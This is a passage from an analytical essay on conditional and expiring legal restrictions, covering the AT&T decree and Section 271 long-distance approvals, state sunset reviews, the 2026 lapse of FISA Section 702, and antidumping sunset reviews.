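The first of these triennial reviews, in 1987, drew about 170 outside organisations and individuals and some 6,000 pages of briefs. In 1982 the Justice Department had wanted the bans to last as long as the local monopolies did. In 1987 it conceded that the monopolies remained but recommended lifting every ban except part of the one on long distance. After reading the responses, it dropped its long-distance proposal and suggested waivers for areas that removed their own barriers to local competition.

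Greene (1987), in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, asked whether each company still controlled the local lines and, if so, whether it could use them against rivals in the new market. The local companies still handled 99.9 per cent of long-distance traffic at one end or the other, and the department had found only 24 customers in the country who bypassed them. Greene thought a company with a local monopoly could generally use it against rivals, though he did not think the monopoly alone justified a ban. He ended the ban on businesses outside telecommunications and let the companies transmit information that others produced. He kept the bans on long distance, manufacturing and producing information.

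Greene also refused to lift the long-distance ban area by area. He expected that the hope of waivers would make the companies resist giving rival carriers equal access and "nibble incessantly at the edges of the restrictions". He preferred to wait until new technology ended the local monopolies across the country.

In *United States of America v. Western Electric Company, et al* (1990), the D.C. Circuit appeals court read the test more generously. A company impeded competition only if it could raise prices or restrict output in the new market, so harm to individual competitors was not enough. The company did not have to rule out every theoretical way of harming competition. If it met the test, Greene had to lift the ban, whatever the effect on local telephone bills or foreign trade.

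Even on this reading, the companies failed the test for long distance and manufacturing. When the FCC wrote its equal access rules, it assumed that the regional companies would stay out of long distance. Until it wrote rules for companies offering both local and long-distance service, the court could not assume that the regional companies would treat rivals fairly. But the FCC had little need for such rules while the ban lasted, so the companies' proof depended partly on a regulator they did not control.

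A different test applied to the ban on information services because AT&T did not oppose lifting it. The appeals court held that section VIII(C) applied only if one of the original parties objected. Without an objection, Greene had to approve the change if it was in the public interest. In deciding this, he had to give weight to the Justice Department's view and ask whether the companies' entry would be certain to lessen competition.

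Greene (1991), in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, wrote that he would keep the ban "without hesitation" if he were free to use his own judgment. The companies still had their local monopolies and Greene still distrusted them, but the burden of proof had changed since 1987. He thought the companies would probably drive out their rivals, but he could not be certain, so he lifted the ban and suspended his order until the appeals were over.

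AT&T's commercial interests therefore helped determine which test applied. AT&T sold long-distance service and equipment, and its opposition to letting the regional companies into either market kept them under the stricter test for both. Government support did not guarantee a waiver. In a case about the signals that set up long-distance calls, Silberman (1992) held for the appeals court that the companies had failed to satisfy section VIII(C), although the government had appealed alongside them.

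Reviews were due every three years, but appeals kept the first one open past 1990 and 1993, when the next two should have started, and a second review never took place. In April 1995 the Justice Department asked the court to modify the decree to permit a trial, according to the filings listed in its *U.S. v. Western Electric Company, Inc., et al*. Congress then replaced the decree with the Telecommunications Act of 8 February 1996, and the US District Court for the District of Columbia ended it as of that date in *United States of America v. Western Electric Company, Inc., et al* (1996). After twelve years, no regional company had met the condition for full entry into long distance.

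### Section 271, step by step

Section 271 of the new Act (U.S. Code, 2011) let the regional companies immediately offer long distance outside their own regions. A company needed the FCC's approval to offer it in each state within its region, which was close to the piecemeal approach that Greene had rejected.

The company first needed a binding agreement to connect its network with that of at least one local competitor that served homes and businesses mainly over its own lines. Rivals could have kept the company out of long distance by not offering such local service. The Act therefore let the company publish general terms for connecting instead, subject to review by the state's telephone regulator, if no such competitor had asked for a connection in time. A request did not count if the state found that the competitor had negotiated in bad faith or broken its own timetable.

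The company also had to satisfy a fourteen-item checklist, which the FCC could neither lengthen nor shorten. Several items required the company to let rivals use parts of its network, including the wires into customers' homes, the switches that route calls, and its poles and underground ducts. Others covered access to emergency calls, directory listings and databases. Customers had to be able to keep their numbers when they changed companies and to dial without extra digits. The last two items covered payments for calls that pass between networks and the resale of the company's services.

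When the company applied, the FCC had to consult the state regulator to verify that the company had met these requirements. It also had to consult the Attorney General, who could evaluate the application by any standard. The Attorney General's view carried "substantial weight" but did not bind the FCC. The Department of Justice usually replied in about five weeks, according to the dates in its *Evaluation Of Section 271 Applications*.

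The FCC had to issue a written decision within 90 days of a Bell company's application. It could approve the application only if the company had met the checklist, would run its long-distance business through a separate affiliate, and would serve the public interest by entering the long-distance market. If the FCC did not decide in time, the application was not automatically approved, and the ban remained in place.

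Under the decree, a company might have to wait for someone to invent an alternative to local wires. Section 271 of the Act made the condition much easier for a company to influence, because most of the checklist described work it could do itself. It could open its switches, fix its ordering systems and apply again, although the public-interest requirement still gave the FCC wide discretion.

The ban on the regional companies had no time limit, but a related restriction on their largest competitors did. Long-distance carriers with more than 5 per cent of the nation's lines could not market their service jointly with local service bought from a regional company for resale. In each state, this restriction ended when the regional company won approval or after 36 months, whichever came first. It therefore ended everywhere in February 1999, before any regional company had won approval.

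### Thirty-nine applications

The table counts the applications listed in the FCC's *BOC Authorization to Provide In-region, InterLATA Services Under Sections 271 and 272* by the year each one ended. One application could cover several states.

| Year | Refused | Withdrawn | Approved | States newly opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1998 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1999 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
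| 2000 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2001 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 2002 | 0 | 3 | 11 | 26 |
| 2003 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 13, and the District of Columbia |
| **Total** | **5** | **9** | **25** | **48, and the District of Columbia** |

In an early decision, in August 1997, the FCC refused the long-distance application of Ameritech, the regional company for Michigan. *FCC Denies Ameritech's Long Distance Application, Establishes Road Map for Future Requests* (Adams, 1998) reports that the FCC praised the company's efforts and accepted that it had the necessary agreement with a competitor, but found that it had not met every requirement. Michigan was the first state for which any company applied, in January 1997, and one of the last to be approved, in September 2003. By then Ameritech belonged to another regional company, SBC, which succeeded on the state's fourth application.

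The first approval went to Bell Atlantic (later Verizon) for New York in December 1999, nearly four years after the Act. Two competitors, AT&T and Covad, appealed and lost (Sunderland 2000, *FCC's Section 271 Approval Stands on Appeal*). The last approval, for Qwest in Arizona, came on 3 December 2003, almost eight years after the Act and almost twenty after the break-up.

The FCC did not refuse any application after October 1998, but companies withdrew eight, probably because they expected a refusal. Several withdrew close to the deadline. SBC withdrew its Texas application after 86 days, filed a new one the same day and won approval less than three months later. The FCC had to decide each application by the deadline, but a withdrawal gave both sides more time.

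Approvals may have become more frequent because the companies had learned what the FCC wanted, or because the FCC had become less demanding. Channel Futures' *Rubber-Stamp Review* took the second view and warned that the approvals were strangling the smaller local carriers. The withdrawals suggest the FCC's scrutiny still mattered, but they do not show whether it had lowered its standards.

### What happened to telephone bills

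Hausman, Leonard and Sidak studied the first two states to win approval, New York and Texas. They compared household bills from the second halves of 1999 and 2000, using Pennsylvania and California, which had no approval yet, as controls. This difference-in-differences method removes changes that affected all the states equally. The sample contained 2,745 households that used AT&T, MCI or Sprint, so the study measured how the established carriers responded to the new competition, not the regional companies' prices.

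The study priced the same number of minutes in both periods and in both states of each pair:

| Monthly long-distance bill | Late 1999 | Late 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $20.03 | $18.09 | −$1.94 |
| Pennsylvania (control) | $20.95 | $20.57 | −$0.39 |
| Texas | $17.52 | $15.72 | −$1.80 |
| California (control) | $14.98 | $15.18 | +$0.20 |

Bills fell by about 8 per cent more in New York than in Pennsylvania, and by about 11.5 per cent more in Texas than in California. The Texas figure depends on an adjustment, because Texas had also cut what long-distance carriers paid to use local networks for calls within the state. Hausman and colleagues attributed 12 percentage points of the fall in prices per minute to that cut.

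They explain the savings partly by the profit a regional company makes on both halves of a call. In their example, it earns 2 cents a minute for connecting a long-distance call, while the long-distance carrier earns 4 cents. When a carrier cuts its price, it earns only 4 cents on each extra minute of calling. A regional company that sells long distance earns nearly 6 cents, so it has more reason to cut the price.

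Between early 1999 and late 2000, the share of households that bought local service from a competitor rose from 3.5 to 17.2 per cent in New York and from 8.0 to 15.1 per cent in Texas. It rose by about one percentage point in each control state. Local bills fell slightly relative to those in the control states, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This is useful evidence that customers gained, though it covers only two pairs of states and a short period after entry. The study can't fully separate the effect of long-distance entry on local competition from the effect of the checklist. New York and Texas came first because their regional companies had opened their networks, which would have helped local competitors anyway. Hausman and his co-authors had consulted for the regional companies for many years, and Hausman had given evidence for them in the 1991 case. Their main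 result fits ordinary economics, but a study by someone without those ties would be stronger evidence.

### After the reward

The FCC treated entry into long distance as a reward for opening the local network. In *Competitive Implications of Bell Operating Company Entry into Long-Distance Telecommunications Services*, an affidavit for the Justice Department, Schwartz (1997) called cooperation by the established local companies critical. The prospect of entering long distance gave those companies a reason to cooperate.

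Suppose a Bell company would lose $50 million a year in local profit by opening its network in one state, but would earn $80 million a year from long distance. It gains $30 million a year by meeting the condition, so it will open the network and collect evidence that it has done so. Once it has approval, though, it can win back some of the $50 million by serving its local rivals badly, and it keeps the $80 million unless the regulator withdraws the approval.

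When Greene lifted the ban on information services, he wrote that once the companies were free, "ample reasons will be found" for not keeping their more expensive promises. Critics of section 271 made the same complaint about local competition. Most of the competitors' gains among households came from AT&T and MCI, which mainly resold the regional companies' own service and so still depended on them after approval.

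Congress had anticipated that a company might stop meeting the conditions after approval. The FCC could then order it to correct the fault, fine it, or suspend or revoke its approval. Revocation was awkward to threaten because the company's long-distance customers would have had to find another carrier. Within weeks of the New York approval, faults in Bell Atlantic's ordering systems lost many of its rivals' orders, and in March 2000 the company agreed to pay $3 million to settle an FCC investigation. The faults may have come from a surge in orders rather than a decision to obstruct rivals, and one episode does not show that compliance fell across the country.

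Approving one state at a time gave the FCC some further leverage. A company that neglected its rivals in New York risked trouble with its application for Massachusetts. This leverage shrank with each approval and disappeared after the last one.

The rule requiring the Bell companies to offer long distance through a separate affiliate was also temporary. It lapsed three years after each approval unless the FCC extended it. The FCC never did, so the rule had ended everywhere by December 2006. The companies mostly kept their affiliates anyway, because offering long distance directly would have brought price regulation. The FCC removed that obstacle in August 2007 and adopted narrower safeguards.

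### Who wants the condition met

The regional Bell companies wanted to pass the test because they were asking the government to lift a ban on themselves. Ending an exclusive right lifts a ban on outsiders instead, so the holder gains if the condition is not met. In the example above, such a holder would face the $50 million loss without the $80 million reward. It could justify spending up to $50 million a year to keep the condition from being met, or at least to keep anyone from proving that it had been. Microsoft had this kind of interest because its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology were to end at AGI.

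Section 271 got the regional companies to open their local monopolies, but Congress had another large market to offer them in return. A government could offer the holder of an exclusive right money or access to a different market in exchange for the same cooperation. The offer would have to be worth more than the holder expected to earn by keeping its rivals out.

If outsiders have to prove the condition instead, they have the right incentive but much less information. Bernard Strassburg, who from 1963 to 1973 ran the FCC bureau responsible for telephone companies, testified at the AT&T trial that the FCC had relied largely on the Bell System for technical information and had very little expertise to check what it was told.

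## Legislative sunset clauses: how often they end in renewal

A sunset clause ends a law or a public body on a set date unless the legislature votes to continue it. The Bell companies had to persuade a judge or a regulator to lift a ban, whereas a body under a sunset clause needs a legislative majority to survive. Sceptics are roughly right that legislatures almost always renew American state agencies and that the date therefore means little, but this is much less true of temporary laws in general.

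### Reviews of state agencies

Colorado passed the first modern state sunset law in 1976, and by 2014 only three states had never had one (Baugus and Bose, *Sunset Legislation in the States*, 2015). These laws typically set the next end date for an agency, licensing board or statute four to twelve years ahead. In Texas, an agency first evaluates itself. The staff of a sunset commission then do their own analysis, and the commission holds hearings and makes a recommendation. If lawmakers do not act on it, the agency closes automatically (Knee Regulatory Research Center, *There Goes the Sun*, 2026).

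Baugus and Bose collected the results of 505 reviews in eleven states, from 2005 to 2014:

| State | Reviews | Boards or laws ended | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| Texas | 79 | 14 | 18% |
| Maryland | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| Nevada | 29 | 3 | 10% |
| Oklahoma | 21 | 2 | 10% |
| Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware | 48 | 0 | 0% |
| Washington and Hawaii | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| **All eleven states** | **505** | **104** | **21%** |
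| **Without Ohio** | **231** | **25** | **11%** |

Ohio reviews many more small boards and ad hoc committees than any other state, and it accounts for three-quarters of the endings. For a body with staff and a budget, 11 per cent is probably the better estimate, though Texas accounts for more than half of the endings outside Ohio. The eleven states are not a random sample, so neither figure is a national rate.

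Abolishing a board does not always end its powers. Maryland's State Board of Electrologists licensed people who remove hair with an electric current. After a review in 2002, the state abolished the board because there were too few electrologists to pay for a separate one. A new committee under the nursing board took over, and electrologists still needed a licence.

### Temporary laws in Israel and the United States

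In Israel, by contrast, most of the temporary laws that Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) studied had expired. Temporary laws grew from 3.49 per cent of all legislation in the first Knesset, Israel's parliament, to 15.41 per cent in the nineteenth. A legislature may write a temporary law for a problem it expects to be short-lived, whereas most American sunset reviews concern permanent organisations whose employees want to keep their jobs.

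Time limits are also common in the US Congress. Gersen describes an "overwhelming portion" of its legislation as temporary. By the mid-1770s, most colonial legislatures already had standing committees to report on the renewal of temporary laws. Congress does not always renew its temporary laws. It let a ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004 after ten years. When parts of the Patriot Act, the main anti-terrorism law of 2001, were due to expire at the end of 2005, Congress extended them for three months and then renewed most of them in March 2006.

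Sometimes a legislature has decided in advance whether it will renew a law. The Sedition Act of 1798 was due to end with John Adams's presidency, and Baugus and Bose think nobody meant to renew it. The tax cuts of 2017 were the opposite case. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres 2022) explains that 23 sections lowering individual income taxes were to expire in December 2025. Such end dates reduced the law's official cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, and critics predicted that Congress would extend the cuts anyway. Congress made most of them permanent in July 2025. A renewal rate that combines laws like these two is weak evidence of whether sunset clauses work.

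### Four reviews in a row

Even when most bodies are renewed at each review, repeated reviews can end many of them. If 89 per cent are renewed each time, and each result is independent of the last, the share that survives four reviews is 0.89⁴, or 63 per cent. At a renewal rate of 79 per cent, it is 39 per cent. Half of the bodies would be gone after about six reviews at the higher rate and about three at the lower one, which is about sixty and thirty years if reviews take place every ten years.

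The results are unlikely to be independent, though, because some bodies are much safer than others. Suppose that 80 per cent of a state's agencies are so well established that the legislature always renews them, while the other 20 per cent have a 45 per cent chance at each review. The first review renews 89 per cent of all the agencies, exactly as before, but the later ones go differently:

| Reviews survived | 89% renewed each time | 79% renewed each time | Mixed group |
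|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 79% | 89% |
| 2 | 79% | 62% | 84% |
| 3 | 70% | 49% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | 39% | 81% |

In the mixed group, legislators renew 99 per cent of the agencies that reach the fourth review. The rate is this high because earlier reviews have already removed the weak agencies, not because agencies have improved or legislators have become more lenient.

In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, the economist Ryan Quandt suggests that the first rounds of review removed a backlog of low-value agencies, after which the remaining agencies learned how to survive and the process became routine. Baugus and Bose's figures start about thirty years after the first sunset laws, so many of the bodies they counted had probably passed earlier reviews. The risk may therefore be higher than 11 per cent at a first review and lower at a fifth.

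Independence can also fail in ways that make termination more likely. One election or budget crisis can threaten every agency up for review that year, and a body that has passed several reviews may face stronger opponents at the next, as the East India Company did in 1813. The figures of 63 and 39 per cent are useful mainly for showing that a small risk at each review adds up.

### Section 702: eighteen years of renewals

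Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) gave the US government a surveillance power rather than an exclusive right, but its history shows in unusual detail how legislators behave as a sunset date approaches. It let intelligence agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the general procedures for up to a year at a time, and the agencies did not need an order for each target. They had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also collect messages between those targets and Americans, and the main objection to the programme is that the Federal Bureau of Investigation can search these messages without a warrant.

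Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) grew out of a temporary law, the Protect America Act, which Congress passed in August 2007 for 180 days and which expired in February 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) recounts that Congress enacted Section 702 in July 2008 with an end date and set a new one in every renewal. Congress renewed the section in 2012 and again in January 2018. It extended the section by about four months in December 2023, through the annual defence bill, and by two years in April 2024, which moved the end date to 20 April 2026.

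This time the leaders of the House of Representatives could not assemble a majority for a long renewal, because some Republicans wanted stronger privacy protections. Congress voted repeatedly as each deadline approached:

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | Five-year renewal, then 18 months | Both failed in the House |
| 17 April | Extension to 30 April | Passed |
| 29 April | Three-year renewal with heavier penalties for abuse | Passed the House 235–191, but never became law |
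| 30 April | Extension to 12 June | Passed, 261–111 in the House |
| 11 June | Another short extension, without changes | Failed in the House 198–218 |

The first extension came after President Trump had demanded eighteen months, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. In return for the second extension, Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the programme, got the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee to press for the release of a secret surveillance court opinion within fifteen days, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). Wyden had given up some leverage in April for a release that depended on others, and the court's order was still unpublished in early December.

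The House's last vote on extending Section 702 failed mainly over an appointment, not the text of the law. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official and political ally, as acting director of national intelligence, and even Democrats who supported the programme refused to extend it under him. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, compared the choice to "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old" (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Seven Democrats voted for the extension and nineteen Republicans voted against it. The bill needed a two-thirds majority under the procedure House leaders had chosen, but it got less than half the votes. Section 702 lapsed at midnight on 12 June.

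### The authorisations that outlived the law

The surveillance continued because the law's transition rules let any order, authorisation or directive in force at the repeal last until its own expiry date. The court had reportedly approved the programme for another year in March. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027, about nine months after the lapse.

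Before the vote, it was unclear whether this would hold. Himes said that no court had tested the idea, and the committee's Republican chairman worried that companies would stop cooperating if they lost their legal protection. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) points out that the transition rules expressly preserve that protection. It also cites a similar dispute after the Protect America Act expired in 2008, in which the surveillance court held that orders to companies under that act remained binding and that it could still enforce them.

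A power therefore continues past its sunset date until the last authorisation then in force expires. If the court had approved the programme on 11 June rather than in March, collection could have continued until June 2027. Longer authorisations would make the problem worse. If a body had the sole right to license a technology until 2040 and could issue ten-year exclusive licences until its last day, it could in effect exclude outsiders until 2050. Drafters could prevent this by ending every licence on the sunset date or after a short, fixed wind-down period.

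The government may also seek other legal authority. Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen asked the secretary of state to have the intelligence agencies prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Without an executive order or a new law, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target once the current approval expires, and will have to show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

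As of early December 2026, Congress had not restored Section 702, although three senior officials, including the attorney general, had asked it to do so. Some members, including Himes, wanted to put a renewal in the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. According to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), he and other senior Democrats were trying to act before newly elected progressives arrived. Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms. On 12 November, a coalition of privacy groups had asked congressional leaders to keep surveillance out of the defence bill, arguing that reformers would have more leverage in the next Congress (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). The sunset had given opponents a vote they could win, but supporters could still choose when to seek another vote and which bill to use.

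### Why legislatures renew

A high renewal rate may mean that the reviewed laws work. If the 11 per cent that end are the failures, renewing the other 89 per cent is not a problem. The US government makes this case for Section 702, saying that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. This shows that the programme is heavily used, but not how much the government would lose if, as most critics want, it needed a warrant to search for Americans' messages.

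Sunset clauses may also end in renewal because the people who benefit are better organised than the people who pay, as the owners of old copyrights were in 1998. Members of a licensed trade have good reason to attend the hearing on their licensing board, while a customer who pays a few dollars more for a haircut does not. Baugus and Bose doubt that many people outside special-interest groups will spend time on a review. They also discuss the theory that reviews are mostly for show and let politicians claim to be holding agencies to account.

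Legislators may also renew a law they dislike because a lapse would do too much harm. Hydropower dams keep running on annual licences to avoid such harm, but a sunset clause provides no similar fallback unless its drafters add one. Very short extensions, which keep the law in force while postponing the argument over it, are a fair sign of this motive, since a legislature satisfied with a law would have little reason to renew it for only ten days.

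The vote in June 2026 also fits this explanation. For years, supporters of Section 702 had warned that a lapse would be dangerous, and Congress had renewed it each time. Once members had reason to think that collection would continue anyway, a lapse seemed less risky, and the House allowed one. The Pulte dispute explains the Democrats' votes equally well, so the case does not show which explanation is right. Still, it suggests that legislators are more willing to let a power expire if the sunset clause provides for an orderly wind-down, though a wind-down also prolongs the power they voted to end.

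These motives often operate together, and the overall renewal rate doesn't show how much each one matters. It would help to know what happened after comparable bodies closed, whether the legislature considered alternatives, and who testified. Reviews of antidumping duties have the same problem.

### What changes at renewal

Defenders of sunset clauses reply that legislatures often change a law when they renew it. Baugus and Bose looked at fifteen reports from several states. Legislatures renewed five boards or statutes without significant change and seven with significant changes or recommendations, abolished two, and deferred a decision on one. Baugus and Bose call the sample nonscientific, but it suggests that counting renewals alone misses much of what reviews do.

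Renewals have been the main occasion for amending Section 702 as well. The act passed in January 2018 required formal procedures for searching the data. The 2024 act made "50-plus reforms", according to the House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026). It required FBI staff to get approval before searching for an American and permanently banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target. The FBI's count of searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Part of the fall came before the 2024 act, so the act can't have caused all of it. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, told Congress that the real number may be much higher because the FBI did not track every search.

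The same act also widened the programme by letting the government use Section 702 to gather information about the international drug trade and demand help from many more kinds of business, which Goitein calls "a dizzying range". Renewal makes amendment more likely, but the majority at the time decides whether the amendment limits the power or expands it.

A Nevada study cited by Baugus and Bose estimated that sunset reviews saved Texas about $784 million over 27 years and cost $29 million. But Jonathan Waller compared states with and without sunset laws and found no statistically significant difference in spending. Both results could be right if the states that most needed reviews were the ones that adopted them. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, which compares all fifty states, finds that sunset provisions reduce the amount of regulation more than the other review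 rules do, though having fewer rules is not always an improvement.

*An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026) makes the boldest claim, which is about economic growth. It distinguishes agency sunsets, sunsets on individual rules, and sunsets led by the executive, and analyses about sixty years of state data, beginning in 1963, with the difference-in-differences method that Hausman and colleagues used on telephone bills. Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute reports that real output per person rose by about 27 per cent, or $9,000, within ten years of adoption, but the description published with the study's data gives $14,000, or 59.8 per cent.

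Both figures are hard to believe. A rise of 27 per cent over ten years means an additional 2.4 percentage points of growth a year, which would roughly double the usual American rate. Most states adopted sunset laws within a few years of each other, and so few never did that good comparisons are scarce. According to the summary, the average effect is meaningfully smaller when the study leaves out poorly matched states, and some groups of states show small or even negative effects. Quandt and Jones also tried a stricter method, comparing each state with a weighted mix of others that had followed a similar path. Only Tennessee, which applies sunsets to rules, showed a robust gain, of about $3,000 per person. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* calls the study the most rigorous test to date, but Quandt works at the institute. The evidence that early reviews can clear out bad agencies is much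 stronger than the evidence for any particular effect on growth.

### Compared with a permanent law

Sunset clauses should be compared with repeal, since permanent laws can end too. If 11 per cent of laws end at each review, a law's annual risk of ending is about 1 per cent with reviews every twelve years and about 3 per cent with reviews every four. Most permanent laws probably face a smaller risk because, as Gerry warned in the First Congress, the president or a single house can block a repeal. Gersen notes that Madison had already predicted at the Constitutional Convention that the difficulty of repeal would lead legislatures to put time limits on doubtful laws.

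Because Section 702 had a sunset clause, its opponents needed only to defeat one renewal bill in one chamber in June 2026. To repeal a permanent version, they would have had to pass a bill through the House and the Senate and get it past a president who wanted the programme extended. They had no realistic chance of doing that, so the surveillance power would still be law.

This comparison assumes that the legislature would have passed the same law without a sunset. If the end date wins over doubters, some temporary laws would not have passed without one. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* finds that Israeli government bills with sunset clauses pass at a significantly higher rate than government bills in general, and that governments use the clauses to overcome objections and avoid close scrutiny. The rate may also be higher because governments attach end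 dates to urgent bills that would have passed anyway.

Underhill and Ayres tested whether sunset clauses increase support for a law. They randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read about a law on drug overdoses or on the health of people with public medical insurance. The law had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant, and it had no sunset, an ordinary sunset or one that depended on an evaluation. Sunsets did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones.

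The experiment took place in late 2019, when Republicans held the Senate and the presidency, and it covered only two subjects, so the political pattern may not hold more generally. Ordinary people reading a short description also have less at stake than legislators trading votes. But how much an end date is worth to a law's opponents depends on how likely the law is to end. An opponent who accepts a state agency expecting an even chance of stopping it at its first review has conceded more than they realize, because the real chance may be closer to one in nine.

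## Antidumping orders and Iran sanctions: what happens if nobody decides

The more votes a body needs to act, the more often the default decides the outcome.

### Five votes out of nine

Suppose a nine-member body controls an exclusive right and needs six votes to act. Five members want the right to continue and four want it to end. If the right expires unless the body renews it, it ends, because the five are one vote short of renewing it. If the right continues unless the body ends it, it stays, because the four are two votes short of ending it.

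If *n* members all vote, *q* votes are needed to act and *k* members want the right to continue, the default settles the matter whenever

> *n* − *q* < *k* < *q*

For a body of nine, this gives:

| Votes needed to act | Supporters of the right at which the default decides |
|---|---|
| 5 | None |
| 6 | 4 or 5 |
| 7 | 3 to 6 |
| 9 | 1 to 8 |

With a simple majority, one side always has the five votes it needs unless somebody abstains. If every member must agree, a single member who prefers the default can secure it. A veto gives its holder the same power.

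### What people accept when the alternative is worse

Economists call the outcome after a failed vote the reversion point. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studied votes in which one official or committee makes a proposal and voters can only accept or reject it. Voters compare the proposal with the reversion point, not with what they would like best. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) applied the idea to officials who want the largest possible budget.

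Suppose an official proposes a school district's budget, and the deciding voter wants to spend $10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If a failed vote would leave the schools with $8 million, the voter will accept a budget of up to $12 million. If it would leave them with $4 million, the voter will accept up to $16 million, so the official can get a bigger budget when the alternative is worse for the voter.

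The same thing can happen when an exclusive right comes up for renewal. Suppose the deciding member of the county council wants the bridge company's monopoly to last four more years, and a chairman who favours the company writes the only proposal. The councillor will accept up to eight more years if the monopoly would otherwise end at once, but no more than six if it would otherwise wind down over two years. The prospect of an abrupt ending can therefore lead to a longer renewal than the prospect of a gentle one. This fits the lapse of Section 702, which had a gentle ending.

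If the monopoly would otherwise continue forever, the chairman can propose nothing. But if an opponent of the company wrote the proposal, the councillor would accept even an immediate end, because ending the monopoly four years too early is better than making it permanent. The outcome therefore depends on both the default and who writes the proposal. The model also assumes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, whereas a real council could reject one proposal and ask for another the following week.

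### American duties on dumped imports

A foreign company dumps a product in the United States when it sells it there for less than its normal value, which is generally the price in its home market. If steel sells for $500 a ton at home and $400 in America, the dumping margin is $100, or 25 per cent of the American price. The government can add a duty to make up the difference if the imports materially injure an American industry. The order imposing the duty protects American producers from some competition, so they have a reason to keep it, but it does not give them an exclusive right, since anyone can still import the steel by paying the duty.

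Until 1995, antidumping orders had no regular review. At the end of 1994, 32 orders from before 1980 were still in force, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that campaigns for free trade. The agreement that created the World Trade Organization then required members to end each duty after five years unless they found that harm would probably continue or return without it.

In the United States, the Commerce Department decides whether dumping is likely, and the US International Trade Commission (USITC) decides whether injury is likely. If either agency's finding is negative, Commerce must revoke the antidumping order, as USITC's *Sunset Reviews* explains. The same rules cover countervailing duties, which offset foreign subsidies.

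An American producer or another domestic party must first tell Commerce that it intends to take part in the review. If none does within 15 days, Commerce revokes the order without further review, according to PolicyRisk's summary of a January 2026 notice. If one does, the Commission decides whether the responses from interested parties justify a full review. A full review includes a public hearing and usually takes up to 360 days. If the responses don't justify one, the Commission relies on the facts it already has and usually finishes within 150 days (USITC's *Understanding Five-Year (Sunset) Reviews*).

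The duty stays in force during the review, so most decisions come in the order's sixth year. If the commissioners split evenly, US law treats the tie as a finding that injury is likely. An order therefore expires if no producer defends it, but once a producer responds, delay and tied votes favor keeping it.

### Which orders ended

USITC's *Five-Year (“Sunset”) Review Status* (2009) covers 712 reviews that began between July 1998 and August 2009, including reviews of countervailing duties:

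| Outcome by 24 August 2009 | Orders |
|---|---|
| Commerce revoked the order because no domestic party responded | 130 |
| Commerce found that dumping or subsidies were unlikely | 9 |
| The Commission found that injury was unlikely | 146 |
| The Commission kept the order | 396 |
| Still pending, or ended in another way | 31 |
| **Total** | **712** |

Of the 285 orders in the first three rows, 130 ended because nobody asked to keep them. Some may have protected factories that had already closed, so ending them may have done producers little harm. But if orders didn't expire by default, somebody would have had to ask for each one to end and argue for it.

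An order could reach the Commission only if somebody at home responded to defend it, yet the Commission still ended 146 of the 542 orders it decided (27 per cent). It ended 5 of 122 orders in expedited reviews (4 per cent) and 141 of 420 in full reviews (34 per cent). An expedited review usually meant that foreign exporters had offered little opposition, so the orders most likely to survive were those with a defender and no serious opponent. However, exporters probably took part more often when they had a good case, so their participation does not explain the whole gap.

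American industries also kept more protection than the count of individual orders suggests. The Commission often reviews duties on one product from several countries together. When cases are counted by product, the Commission ended all the duties in only 24 of 177, or 14 per cent.

Cato's count covers only antidumping orders, up to May 2005. Domestic producers defended 255 of the 335 orders. Commerce found dumping likely in all 255 cases and the Commission found injury likely in 194, so 24 per cent of the defended orders ended. Over a similar period Canada revoked 40 of 85 orders and the European Union 36 of 82, which Cato presents as evidence that American reviews are unusually lenient towards producers. But the 24 per cent leaves out the 80 American orders that nobody defended. Counting those, the United States ended 42 per cent of its orders, close to Canada's 47 and Europe's 44. The comparison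 supports Cato only if the foreign totals also leave out undefended orders.

In recent years the Commission has ended fewer orders. In 2024 it completed 78 reviews and kept the duty every time, according to its annual report to Congress, while another six reviews stopped before a decision. On 4 November 2026 the Commission announced that it was keeping the duties on steel grating from China (USITC 2026).

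A single year is a small sample, and many of the weaker orders had already ended by then, just as weak state agencies tend to disappear at their first reviews. One long-lived group is the duties on steel reinforcing bars from eight countries, which began in September 2001. Commerce ended South Korea's in 2007, but the other seven were still in force in December 2024 (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024).

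### Why the agencies usually find that harm is likely

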